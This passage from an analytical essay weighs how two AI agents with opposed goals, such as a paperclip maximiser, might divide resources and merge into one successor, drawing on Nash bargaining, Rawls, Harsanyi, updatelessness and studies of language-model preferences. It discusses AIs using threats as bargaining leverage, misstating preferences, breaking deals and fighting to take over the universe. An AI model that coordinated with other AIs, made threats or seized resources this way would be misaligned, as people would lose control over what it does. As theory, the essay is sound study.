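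In the main set of scenarios where the rules disagreed, participants who saw only numbers picked the option favored by the product rule in 116 of 216 answers and the option favored by the sum rule in 37. Participants who saw charts picked the product rule's option in 145 to 165 of 216 answers and the sum rule's option in 24 to 38, depending on which charts they saw.

The results without charts are harder to interpret because many participants may have struggled with the numbers. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 answers matched it, not far above the third expected from guessing. GPT-4 also leaned towards the product but often failed to choose proposals that both rules favoured.

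Maximin would also choose the third proposal in the scenario above, so that choice can't distinguish a preference for the product from concern for the worst off. Moore and colleagues therefore compared maximin and the product separately, and people again strongly preferred the product. They also preferred it to the sum with an inequality penalty of any size, except where the two rules never disagreed.

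This is fairly strong evidence that the plain sum doesn't describe what people consider a good compromise. It is weaker evidence about what A and B should sign, because the participants were outsiders and being asked for the "best compromise" may have encouraged them to look for something every group could accept.

The experimenters also chose to count no improvement as zero. If they had started each group at 1,000 instead, the product would favour the second proposal too, because 1,001 × 1,101 × 1,101 is more than 1,051 × 1,051 × 1,051.

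### Choosing the zero

A and B face the same problem. The Nash solution removes the need to agree on a unit of utility, but it makes the division depend on which outcome counts as no deal.

| What no deal means | A's and B's utilities without a deal | A's share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gets any resources | 0 and 0 | 67% |
| An even fight that wastes nothing | 0.5 and 0.5 | 63% |
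| B can deny A any benefit from fighting | 0 and 0.5 | 41% |
| A can deny B any benefit from fighting | 0.5 and 0 | 83% |
| All the resources go to something B hates | 0 and −1 | 89% |

Threats can therefore change the contract even if nobody carries them out. If the agents start from an even fight and B finds a way to make fighting worthless to A, A's share falls from 63% to 41%. Before they negotiate, each agent has a reason to invest in ways of hurting the other. An agent would also get better terms if its odds of victory improved.

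Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, quote Rawls's complaint that the bargaining approach lacks a morally acceptable starting point. They consider two starting points, one where both parties have nothing and one where each has half of everything. In the running example, the first gives A 67%. The second gives A 50%, because an even split is already on the Pareto frontier. If some resources suited A better and others suited B better, the agents could improve on an even split by trading.

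*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) discusses the same choice for a person who treats rival moral theories as bargainers. The person could give each theory its worst available outcome, or pick one theory at random to decide everything, with each theory's chance equal to the person's confidence in it. For A and B, picking one of them with even odds to decide everything gives the same expected utilities as an even fight that wastes nothing.

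If we set the zero at each agent's worst outcome, A's share depends on whether we count outcomes that neither agent would choose, such as using the resources in a way that B hates. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest counting only outcomes on the Pareto frontier, which returns the zero to having no resources and A's share to 67%.

That seems the best of these choices for agents behind a veil, because it ignores their weapons. In this example, both agents would also prefer the result to an even fight, since 0.667 and 0.577 are both above 0.5. But the choice is a judgment about fairness, and the argument for the Nash solution takes it as given.

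The agents should also bargain over everything at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who is torn equally between two moral theories and has two decisions to make. The first theory gives most weight to how she spends a charity budget, and the second to whether she kills one person to save two. If she applies the Nash solution to each decision separately, she tosses a coin both times. If she treats them as one decision, she follows each theory on the issue to which it gives most weight, and both theories rank this above the coin tosses. A and B would lose similar gains from trade if they negotiated a separate Nash solution for each resource.

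### What the fitted units leave out

Both agents have a rescaled utility of 1 at the Nash solution because we chose the units to make this true. It doesn't mean that they benefit equally. In the published version of *Utility comparison and the theory of games*, Shapley describes such utility comparisons as "implicit in the solution".

The fitted units also depend on how much there is to divide. If the resources doubled and each agent's preferences and utility formula stayed the same, the Nash solution would still give A two thirds, but the fitted weight on A would fall from 0.464 to 0.38.

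This is a serious drawback if we have other evidence about how much the parties stand to gain. In Harsanyi's example of two patients and one dose of antibiotic, suppose each patient's utility is zero without the drug. The Nash solution would then be to toss a fair coin, even though one patient would gain decades of life and the other only a few months. Similarly, if all the resources would give B a utility of only 0.1 on a common scale, the Nash solution would still give A two thirds of them, while equal weights would give A nearly all of them.

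Rachmilevitch (2012) defends ignoring such differences even when we can compare utilities. If two people divide a good, one shouldn't get less just because the other wants it more intensely. That is reasonable when the intensity is a matter of taste, but much less so when it reflects a medical need.

The objection is weaker for A and B unless they agree on a common scale. They might reject the Nash solution if both accepted an observer's comparison between their goals. Without such a comparison, the Nash solution at least prevents either agent from gaining by scaling up its own utilities.

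Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively reject the Nash solution for moral uncertainty, partly because of how it treats risk. The solution maximises an average logarithm, which makes the chooser cautious about which theory is right but not about ordinary gambles. A donor torn between fighting poverty and helping animals might like the rule because it recommends splitting the money. But if, under each theory, every extra dollar to its cause adds the same value, the rule rates a coin toss for the whole sum as highly as the split, which many donors wouldn't accept.

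A and B have less reason to object, since they judge gambles by expected utility and would be indifferent between the split and the toss. Because the Nash solution violates independence, they should use it, like maximin, only to choose the weights. In the running example, they could then build a successor that maximises 0.464·u_A + 0.536·u_B.

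## Whether agents would keep the agreement once they know who they are

Suppose A accepts that someone who didn't know whether they were A or B would choose equal weights, which give A 75% of the resources. A also knows that it has a 90% chance of winning a war, so its expected utility is 0.9 from fighting and only 0.75 from merging. A has always known what it wants and roughly how strong it is, so it is unclear why an imagined choice behind a veil of ignorance should stop it from fighting.

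### Agreements nobody made

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised this problem in *The Original Position* (1973). He granted for the sake of argument that people behind the veil would choose Rawls's principles, but objected that nobody has made that choice and that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

One of his examples is a poker game in which the players discover, mid-hand, that the deck is a card short. One player wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. He would certainly have agreed to throw in such hands if asked before the game, but nobody asked, so he isn't breaking a promise. The first player can still argue that throwing in the hand is fair and sensible, but that argument has to succeed on its own merits. The imagined agreement only draws attention to it.

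In another example, someone who didn't know the value of his painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday.

Dworkin distinguishes a person's antecedent interest from their actual interest. Betting on the horse with the best odds is in your antecedent interest even if it loses, while your actual interest is to bet on the winner. Equal weights are in the antecedent interest of a representative who doesn't know which agent it represents, because they maximise its expected utility. But A knows which agent it is, and equal weights aren't in its actual interest if it would probably win a war.

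He allows that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. A doctor may give a transfusion to an unconscious patient who would agree to it if awake. But that patient would agree in his actual circumstances, while A would refuse in its own.

Dworkin argues that if the veil is meant only to stop people from bargaining for unfair advantages, we could do that more directly by letting them keep all their knowledge and ruling out obviously unfair terms. The veil also changes which choice is prudent. A cautious representative might give A a weight of only 62% in case it turns out to represent B, and A could ask why it should accept a lower weight because of a fear it doesn't have. If a higher weight for A is obviously unfair, we can exclude it without the veil, and otherwise we can't defend the veil as a way of excluding unfair terms.

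In Rawls's defense, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the original position was meant as a thought experiment to help people work out what their existing convictions about justice commit them to, not as a way to create new obligations. Dworkin didn't reject hypothetical reasoning altogether, and used it in his own account of justice, as Clayton points out in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning* (2015).

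This reply seems right, but it limits what the veil can do. Someone who already believes that strength shouldn't decide how people divide resources may discover that this belief commits them to something like equal weights. If A doesn't hold that belief, the thought experiment can't reveal any such commitment.

### Strains of commitment and a sense of justice

The parties in Rawls's original position choose principles once and for all, and Rawls says they mustn't make an agreement unless they could honour it even if the worst happened to them. Otherwise they aren't acting in good faith. He calls the difficulty of keeping such an agreement the strains of commitment.

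Rawls uses this idea against the principle of average utility, which might require some people to accept worse prospects for their whole lives so that others could gain more. *The Strains of Commitment* notes that some readers consider this the key to his case against utilitarianism. He expects people to find his own principles easier to accept, because under them everyone's basic liberties are secure and even the worst off benefit from social cooperation.

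In a merger, the strain falls on the stronger agent instead. If A would win a war 90% of the time, B could expect only 0.1 from fighting, so B has no reason to break any of the agreements discussed so far. A does, because compared with fighting it gives up 0.15 under equal weights and 0.28 under maximin. The strains of commitment therefore count against maximin here, although Rawls used them to support it.

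Rawls acknowledges that people who benefit from unjust institutions may find it hard to accept the changes his principles require. He adds that they will know they couldn't have kept their position anyway. This gives an agent little reason to accept the changes if it could probably keep everything by force.

*Rawls's Instrumentalism* raises a related objection. If the parties care only about advancing their own plans and know that the principles may force them to sacrifice those plans, choosing the principles is irrational by their own standards. This applies well to a paperclip maximiser. Before endorsing any rule for dividing resources, it would calculate how many paperclips it would lose under that rule.

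Rawls can answer that real citizens have different motives from the parties. The parties are self-interested, but he assumes that citizens have a sense of justice, which he defines as a normally effective desire to comply with the principles. A citizen knows their situation and could exploit it, but chooses not to. Rawls also thinks that just institutions strengthen this desire over time, because people tend to grow attached to whatever supports their own good.

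According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls wanted a society to be stable because its members are committed to justice, not merely because they fear punishment or happen to benefit. He thought complete amoralists were largely a philosophical invention, and that the few who exist are sociopaths. But if A has no sense of justice, Rawls's argument gives it no reason to acquire one.

Harsanyi's answer is similar. He distinguished a person's personal preferences, which guide most of what they do, from their moral preferences, which they have only in the perhaps rare moments when they force themselves to be impartial. The impartial observer argument describes what these moral preferences should be. Harsanyi didn't claim that they always override personal ones, and he thought moral rules could guide only people who wanted to be moral. So A could agree that an impartial observer would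 recommend equal weights and still start a war.

Harsanyi and Rawls both rely on a motive that agent A may lack. Without that motive, A's only good reason to keep the agreement is that doing so serves its own goal.

### The remote-controlled cake maker

Agents can have a reason to keep the agreement if they expect to benefit from being the kind of agent that keeps agreements. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned its own situation. Oesterheld illustrates the idea with two agents who will share some cake.

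Agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. If s and v are the amounts of each flavour an agent receives, their utilities are

u₁ = 2s₁ + v₁ and u₂ = s₂ + 2v₂.

On day two, each agent will get two buttons that control a distant machine, and can press only one of them. The first button sends some cake to the agent who presses it. The second sends 20% more cake to the other agent. The machine makes a single flavour, and on day one neither agent knows which. They can't communicate on day two, but they think so much alike that each can count on the other to reach the same conclusion about whether to cooperate.

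The agents' positions are symmetrical on day one, so they would naturally agree to maximise u₁ + u₂. Suppose the machine turns out to make strawberry cake, and each agent can either keep one unit or send the other 1.2 units. Agent 1 should keep its unit, because it values that unit at 2, while agent 2 would value 1.2 units at only 1.2. Agent 2 should send 1.2 units to agent 1, who values them at 2.4. Agent 1 then gets all the cake, for a utility of 4.4, and agent 2 gets nothing. If the machine makes vanilla cake instead, agent 2 gets all of it.

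On day two the agents learn that the cake is vanilla. The agreement now gives agent 1 nothing, although it could have had one unit by ignoring agent 2. Oesterheld suggests that if the agents chose their weights at this point, 2u₁ + u₂ might seem more natural. A unit of vanilla then counts for 2 whoever eats it, so only the total amount of cake matters. Each agent sends the larger portion to the other, and both end up with 1.2 units instead of 1.

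If the two flavours are equally likely, the policies compare like this:

| Policy | Utilities if strawberry (agents 1 and 2) | Utilities if vanilla (agents 1 and 2) | Each agent's expected utility on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their own cake | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| Choose the weights on day two | 2.4 and 1.2 | 1.2 and 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Choose equal weights on day one and keep them | 4.4 and 0 | 0 and 4.4 | 2.2 |

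On day one, both agents prefer the last policy, even though they know it will leave one of them with nothing. They therefore want to commit to it before they find out which flavour the machine makes.

Thinking alike isn't enough to make the agents keep the agreement. Once agent 1 knows the flavour is vanilla, it gets 0 if both agents keep the agreement and 1 if both abandon it, so it does better by abandoning it, even if its choice also settles what agent 2 does. An updateless agent would still keep the agreement, because it continues to judge the policy from the standpoint of day one. It accepts the loss because the same policy would have given it 4.4 if the machine had made strawberry.

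The other agent has to reason the same way. If agent 1 always honours the agreement and agent 2 always keeps its own cake, agent 1 gets 2 if the flavour is strawberry and 0 if it is vanilla. It averages 1, less than it would get if neither agent cooperated.

An agent that isn't updateless could get the same benefits by binding itself on day one, for instance by programming the buttons in advance. Dworkin's objection wouldn't apply to this, because he thought an actual contract is a strong reason to hold people to its terms, even if they misjudged their interests when they signed. The updateless agent makes the stronger claim that it will act as though it had signed, even if it never had the chance.

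### A time before the agents knew their goals

Oesterheld says that updatelessness makes the original position's argument for equal weights more appealing, because updateless agents decide from a similar perspective. But the cake agents know what they want all along and are ignorant only of a fact about a machine. To reproduce Harsanyi's veil, A would have to go back to a time before it knew that it was A, and it isn't clear that there was such a time.

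If A has always been a paperclip maximiser, it can put itself only behind Vickrey's veil, which hides strength but not goals. Behind that veil, it might agree to be generous when it is strong in return for generosity when it is weak. But it has no reason to be generous to a thumbtack maximiser simply because it might have been one. In a world where it wanted thumbtacks, a generous policy would produce more thumbtacks, which A doesn't actually care about.

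To go back further, A would have to set aside its goal as well, and then it would have no way to rank policies. Averaging over every goal it might have had would require probabilities and a common unit, which the impartial observer also lacked. An updateless agent might have a better reason than other agents to keep a promise made behind the veil, but it would have just as much trouble working out what the promise was.

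*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post about Oesterheld's proposal on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, gives a more ordinary example. Two brothers are sharing a pizza. They would usually take half each, but one is much hungrier and likes pizza more. Either brother could have been the hungrier one, and if they had made a rule before they knew who it would be, they might well have agreed to give him more. An updateless pair would follow this rule even though they never discussed it.

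The example is persuasive partly because the brothers have a lot in common, including a shared past that a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI lack. At many earlier dinners, neither brother knew who would be hungrier at this one. Both can also compare one person's hunger with another's.

The post expresses scepticism about using updatelessness for compromises between value systems, because people may be unable to follow through once they learn they are on the losing side. There also seems to be no true original position unless we go back to a "logical prior", roughly the probabilities an agent would have before it had worked anything out, and the author admits to not understanding what that would involve.

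Even someone who has barely thought about the question probably has some idea whether their values would gain from an updateless deal. If they commit because they expect to gain, they can't assume that agents who expect to lose will commit too. CLR concludes that such small asymmetries can be enough to break the link between the agents' decisions.

In the cake example, the agreement can survive a fairly large asymmetry if both agents respond only to their expected utilities. If strawberry is more likely than vanilla, agent 2 still prefers the day-one agreement to choosing weights on day two until the chance of strawberry exceeds 62.5%, and to no cooperation at all until the chance reaches about 71%. Above that second threshold, the agents would have to agree on terms that gave agent 2 more. The asymmetry is a bigger problem if the agents never actually make an agreement, because each then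 has to guess which terms the other has in mind.

Oesterheld concludes that information can be harmful if it would shift the weights, so agents should commit to being updateless before they learn it. He doubts that this will matter much for his own proposal, which concerns cooperation across a vast universe, because nobody is likely to learn enough about such a universe to know whom a compromise favours. The problem is more serious for A and B, who may need only a rough estimate of each other's weapons to know which of them a compromise favours.

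### Signing before anyone knows who is stronger

A and B may not have to imagine being ignorant, though, because real agents are often unsure who would win a war. An agreement they sign while unsure is an actual contract, and each can judge it by its own goal.

Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning everything and the fight wastes nothing. Fighting is then worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so A will accept any merger that gives it at least 60% of the resources. B needs a utility of 0.4, and since 0.4² is 0.16, it will accept any merger that gives it at least 16%. Both therefore prefer merging to fighting if A's share is between 60% and 84%.

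Equal weights, at 75%, fall within this range. So does maximin, at 61.8%, though it leaves A only slightly better off than fighting. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reflect each side's strength by matching its odds of victory, but they fall outside the range because they give B a utility of only 0.33, which is less than B expects from fighting. Fighting would have to destroy about 31% of the resources before B accepted those weights.

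More generally, if A's chance of winning is p, the acceptable shares for A run from p to

1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

The width of this range is p(1 − p). At even odds the range is 50% to 75%, the widest possible, although equal weights only just satisfy B. If A has a 90% chance of winning, the range is 90% to 99%. If both sides know for certain who would win, the range has zero width, so they have nothing to agree on.

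We can also start from a division and ask how strong A can be before one side would rather fight.

| Rule | A's share | Both agents accept if A's chance of winning is |
|---|---|---|
| Even split of resources | 50% | 29% to 50% |
| Maximin | 62% | 38% to 62% |
| Nash solution, with no resources as the zero | 67% | 42% to 67% |
| Equal weights | 75% | 50% to 75% |
| Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | 89% | 67% to 89% |

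A rule chosen without regard to strength thus works only when the agents' actual strengths happen to suit it. Maximin's range is the most nearly centred on even odds, so two agents who believed they were about equally strong could adopt it with little risk that one would refuse. If A were clearly stronger, equal weights would be easier to agree on. These ranges would be wider if fighting destroyed resources.

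The agents' estimates of their chances must also be compatible. If A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 60%, A wants at least 70% of the resources and B won't let it have more than 64%, so both would choose to fight. They can still agree if they are only a little overconfident. Some division is acceptable to both as long as each believes its chance of winning is at most 61.8%. If both believe it is exactly 61.8%, only the maximin division is acceptable.

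Agents do better by agreeing before they learn who would win. Suppose A and B are about to find out for certain, and each currently has an even chance. If they wait, the winner will take everything, so each expects 0.5. If they agree on the maximin division now, each gets 0.618, although the agent that would have won will later wish they had waited.

That agent will also want to break the agreement, but A and B can prevent this in a way most signatories can't, by building the successor and handing over their resources before the news arrives. After that, neither agent exists separately, so neither can change its mind. The successor wouldn't want to change the weights either, because it would judge any change by the weights it already has.

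If the agents can't finish the successor in time, each has to decide how far to trust the other. Harsanyi and the legal scholar Donald Regan disagreed about how reliable promises need to be. Harsanyi held that people may break promises only in rare cases, and that promising would stop working among act utilitarians, who do whatever has the best consequences each time. In *On Preferences and Promises*, Regan (1985) gave the example of Damon, who has promised to meet Pythias for lunch but wakes up with a mild hangover and may stay in bed. Pythias knows this can happen, but it still makes sense for him to go to the restaurant if there is about an even chance that Damon will come.

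Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war against B, and that if B hands over its resources first, A could break the agreement and leave B with nothing. Under equal weights, B would give up an expected payoff of 0.4 for a chance at 0.5, so it should go ahead only if it is at least 80% confident that A will keep its word. Under maximin, B has more to gain, so 65% is enough. If the two sides were equally likely to win, equal weights would require complete confidence, because B could already expect 0.5 from fighting. A side therefore needs more confidence that the other will keep the agreement when it has less to gain from it.

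### Negotiating under the threat of a random draw

The odds of winning a war are a poor basis for a fair agreement, but the agents could choose a different outcome to follow if they fail to agree. Dai has proposed a way to do this for an AI meant to represent a group of people. The group first creates one AI for each member, with that member's utility function. A supervising process will pick one of these AIs at random at a set time and let it take over the universe. Until then, the AIs can negotiate and get help enforcing whatever they agree on.

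For A and B, the draw would be worth the same as an even fight that wasted nothing, so they would accept the same range of deals, from 50% to 75% for A. If they agreed on one, it wouldn't matter which AI the supervisor picked, because the winner would have to carry out the agreement. The proposal doesn't need a veil or a common unit of utility, since each agent only has to compare the deal with its own chance in the draw. It doesn't determine which deal in that range they will reach.

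The draw replaces military strength, but an AI could still threaten to do something terrible unless the others gave way. Dai suggested programming each AI to count no outcome as worse than the draw. If B threatened to use all the resources for something A hated, A would rate that outcome at 0.5, the same as the draw, and have no reason to give in.

The designers would have to apply this minimum to threats but not to the possible results of the draw itself. If A also counted losing the draw as 0.5, it would value the draw as a whole at 0.75, the average of 0.5 and 1. B would do the same. A would then demand at least 75% of the resources and B at least 56%, so no deal would be possible.

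People could also gain by misdescribing what they want. Someone whose ideal amount of some good is 6 could tell their AI that it is 12. The AI could then appear to compromise by accepting 6 in return for concessions on something else. This would be harder if the supervisor could read the members' real preferences from their brains, but some people might then change their preferences to get a better deal.

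A more basic difficulty is that powerful members have little reason to accept an equal chance in the draw. Dai regards the distribution of bargaining power as a largely separate question, and the draw could be unequal. If A had a 60% chance and B had 40%, the acceptable range would again be 60% to 84%. The agents would have the same bargain as under the threat of war, without the risk of destroying anything.

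But Dai's AIs have a supervisor that conducts the draw and enforces its result, and two AIs powerful enough to fight over the universe may not have one. If negotiations failed and A lost the draw, A would have to let B take everything even though A still had a good chance of winning a war.

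## Whether either framework fits agents that are not human

Harsanyi and Rawls were writing about human societies, and some of their premises depend on that more than others. The aggregation theorem depends on it least, because it requires only that each party's preferences among gambles satisfy the four VNM conditions. A machine that ranks gambles by their expected number of paperclips satisfies all four.

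No one writes a utility function into today's language models, but they might still acquire one during training. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers tried to find out whether this happens.

### Do language models have utility functions?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing on a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The more capable the model, the better a single utility function predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples showed cyclic preferences, such as P over Q, Q over R and R over P.

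The models also judged gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100. As models got larger, the utility they assigned to a gamble came closer to the average utility of its prizes, the property Harsanyi's theorem relies on. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested the four VNM conditions directly and found that models satisfy them more often when they reason before answering.

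A model's ranking of options is more stable than the strength of its preferences between them. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose among investments. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, but adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. This complicates a merger because a weighted sum depends on the strength of preferences as well as their order.

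*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) measured how much the strength of a model's preferences depends on its task. Five models compared 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. Their overall rankings hardly changed, but for the median pair of outcomes, the ratio between the two utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, compared preventing an AI's self-modification with preventing one death in each of seven world regions. It ranked preventing the self-modification higher for six of the regions when writing a school essay, and for none when it had no stated task.

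Suppose A and B use a reference outcome to set B's unit of utility, and the value B puts on resources relative to that outcome varies by the same factor of 2.47. If the original unit is in the middle of this range, equal weights could give A between 38% and 90% of the resources, depending on what B was writing when someone measured its preferences.

Another possibility is that a model has several sets of preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven fairly small models, with at most 35 billion parameters. In questions about whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every combination of model and task, the inconsistencies were too systematic to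 come from one utility function plus independent random errors. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better.

On this view, a model is something like a parliament, so B would have to settle the weights of its own members before it could negotiate with A. But not all of these rankings can be values, because the same method found almost five rankings in one model's answers about which of two cities has more people, a question with a correct answer.

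Some of the apparent coherence may also come from averaging. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, in 12 sets of comparisons per model. In 36 of the 60 sets, the answers fitted a single ranking at least weakly, but in only 8 did they fit it decisively. Presenting the options in the opposite order changed the result in 26 of 30 cases. Yet when they averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have tidy and very similar rankings. For three of those four, the ranking didn't match any of the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, which could have produced part of the coherence they found.

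The models in Wasson and colleagues' study had to answer without reasoning first, which probably made them less consistent. But Trhlik and colleagues let their models reason and still found large effects of context.

These preferences also may not motivate anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), a fitted utility function predicted about 94% of seven models' choices between outcomes. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition. If a text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Blind judges preferred the texts written for high-ranked outcomes 51% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the model to do well produced the better text 77% of the time. A model like this could negotiate in detail over merger weights without acting on the preferences those weights were supposed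 to represent.

Current language models meet the theorem's main premise only roughly. Two AIs that wanted to merge could probably get closer to it, because preferences can be trained. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a model to adopt chosen attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched them. A and B could each settle on an explicit utility function before signing, although an agent whose preferences were unclear would be choosing what to want.

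### Does a rational agent need one?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) disputes the view, held by many writers on AI, that advanced systems will become expected-utility maximisers because anything else would be irrational. Its main target is completeness, the condition that an agent can compare any two options.

Suppose B wants both thumbtacks and staples but has no exchange rate between them. It prefers eleven boxes of thumbtacks to ten, but has no preference between five boxes of staples and either amount of thumbtacks. The usual argument against such preferences is that someone could exploit them. B might swap its eleven boxes of thumbtacks for the staples, then swap the staples for ten boxes of thumbtacks, and end up with one box fewer than it started with.

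Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, that B can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. B gave up eleven boxes of thumbtacks, so it refuses ten. It can follow this rule without inventing an exchange rate, as long as it remembers its past choices. They add that for many utility functions, choosing perfectly coherently would take an impractical amount of computation.

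This seems right, and it complicates the merger without making it impossible. We can describe B with two utility functions, one for thumbtacks and one for staples, and say that B prefers an option only when both functions favour it. If the successor must respect any preference that A and B share, its objective is a weighted sum of three functions instead of two. The contract then has to set a rate between thumbtacks and staples, although B has no view on that rate. The agents could instead let the successor have incomplete preferences, but it would then need another way to choose whenever A's goal and B's goals conflicted.

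Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think incomplete preferences could also make AI safer. They describe a system that has complete preferences within each task but can't compare outcomes across different sequences of tasks. It would pursue its current task without trying to manipulate its users into giving it easier ones. It would also have no overall objective to contribute to a merger. This fits Dai's worry about mergers between AIs that accept human correction and AIs that don't. So the agents most likely to want a value handshake also come closest to satisfying Harsanyi's premise.

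### Imagining life as a paperclip maximiser

Harsanyi's impartial observer needs much more than coherent preferences, because the observer has to compare being A with being B. Harsanyi thought we make such comparisons by imagining ourselves in another person's place. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he justified this with the similarity postulate. Once we allow for differences in things like taste and education, we should assume that other people's basic psychological reactions are much like our own.

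Suppose A has no feelings or experiences. An observer might try to imagine being A with three quarters of the resources, and then with none. There is nothing to imagine in either case, so the observer might conclude that both are about as good as dreamless sleep. Then the observer's utility for being A is the same under every division, so A no longer affects which division is best. If B has feelings and enjoys having resources, the observer will give B everything. If B feels nothing either, all divisions are equally good and the observer can't recommend one.

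Harsanyi's assumptions require the observer to rank A's positions as A does, and A prefers having more resources. The observer can do this by scoring A's positions by the number of paperclips. But imagination won't help the observer decide how much a trillion extra paperclips should count against an improvement in B's position. When we imagine someone else's tedious job, we can at least draw on our own experience of boredom.

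Harsanyi also made the comparison in a more intellectual way, by calculating utilities from the causes of each party's preferences. Mongin calls this the causal account and classes it as a kind of empathy that doesn't require sympathy, since a historian can understand people without wishing them well. The causal account also avoids an old objection that an observer who fully took on A's mind would no longer be the one making the comparison.

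Part of this account fits machines better than people. An economist has to infer a person's utilities from their choices, but Buchanan and Foster could read some models' logits, the scores the models assign to possible answers, directly from the models' internal calculations. With enough work, an observer might be able to explain everything A does.

Harsanyi relied on "basic psychological laws governing people's choice behavior", but the observer might still have no such law that covers both A and B. One could be a neural network and the other a conventional search program.

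Even two language models with the same design wouldn't have an obvious common unit of utility. A model's choice probabilities depend on its logits divided by its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. If we double all the logits and the temperature, the model behaves as before. So if model A's logits are twice as large as model B's, A's preferences aren't necessarily twice as strong. We could stipulate that equal logits count equally, but this would be another convention about units.

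The causal account is supposed to predict people's satisfaction, which we know from our own lives. For machines that feel nothing, it can predict only behaviour, so we can use it to explain their preferences but not to compare them.

### Goals without anyone to benefit

A's goal can be achieved without making A any better off. If A's goal is to fill the universe with paperclips, for example, that could happen after A has been switched off. A goal is satisfied when the world is a certain way, while an agent's welfare is how well things go for the agent itself. People usually have both goals and welfare, so Harsanyi could treat their preferences as a guide to their welfare. A machine's preferences may not be a guide to its welfare, if it has any.

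Some philosophers think that satisfying a machine's goals could be good for it even if it feels nothing. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, programs that use a language model to make plans from written records of their goals and observations. One such agent, in a simulated town, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, so it invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. On many theories, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about, and on those theories this agent wanted the party to happen. A leading theory of welfare holds that someone's life goes better when they get what they want. Together, these views imply that a successful party was good for the agent.

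Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that satisfying an agent's desires can benefit it even if it isn't conscious. They point out that someone's life can improve while they are asleep if something they wanted happens. They also imagine a being that behaves just like a person but has no experiences. If satisfying its desires doesn't benefit it, it's hard to see why that would change if it were given a single permanent experience of a blank white visual field.

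Other philosophers hold that things can be good or bad only for a conscious subject. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, grants for the sake of argument that some things that make a life go well needn't be experienced, and that AIs without consciousness could have preferences, but he still denies that such AIs could have welfare. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Lee answers the example of sleep by requiring only that a being is capable of consciousness, which a sleeping person is and an unfeeling paperclip maximiser isn't. This matters because, as *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* points out, nearly everyone agrees that having welfare is enough to give a being moral status.

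A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI*, gives a counterexample to the view that having goals is enough for an agent to count morally. We could interpret a short program as wanting to print as many prime numbers as possible, yet switching it off doesn't seem wrong. And if its desires did count, it isn't clear why we shouldn't fill the universe with copies of something similar to maximise desire satisfaction.

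One could answer that the prime-printing program is too simple to have real desires, but one would then have to decide how complex a goal must be. A powerful paperclip maximiser would presumably be complex enough. Yet it may differ from the prime printer mainly in planning better and being more able to achieve its goal, and these seem poor reasons to think that its success is good for anyone. The example of the blank visual field doesn't settle the matter, because someone who thinks consciousness matters can reply that the relevant experiences must be connected to what the being wants.

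Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest, as a practical test, that we should presume a new kind of entity has welfare if its goals conflict strategically with ours and political institutions could reduce the conflict. A and B would easily pass, but partly because they are dangerous, which seems to have little to do with whether anything is good or bad for them.

It may become possible to measure something like welfare in AI systems. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they chose in a virtual environment. The two often matched, but Tagliabue and Dung remain uncertain whether they were measuring welfare. A review, *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), describes a study by Ren and colleagues that located a zero point on models' utility scales, separating positive outcomes from negative ones. Such a zero point would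 be useful for maximin but wouldn't provide a common unit. Ren and colleagues take no position on whether the models feel anything.

If neither A nor B has any welfare, Harsanyi's moral argument for equal weights does not apply to them, because equal weights were meant to show equal concern for everyone whose life could go well or badly. The two agents might still agree on equal weights as a convenient compromise, but if their successor ignored one agent's goals, that would not be unfair to anyone.

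### Malicious preferences

In the same 1977 essay, Harsanyi excluded clearly antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, so it can't be obliged to help people hurt each other. He still included spiteful people in the moral community and excluded only the hostile part of their personality.

We can add some malice to the running example by supposing that B also dislikes A's success, so that its utility is

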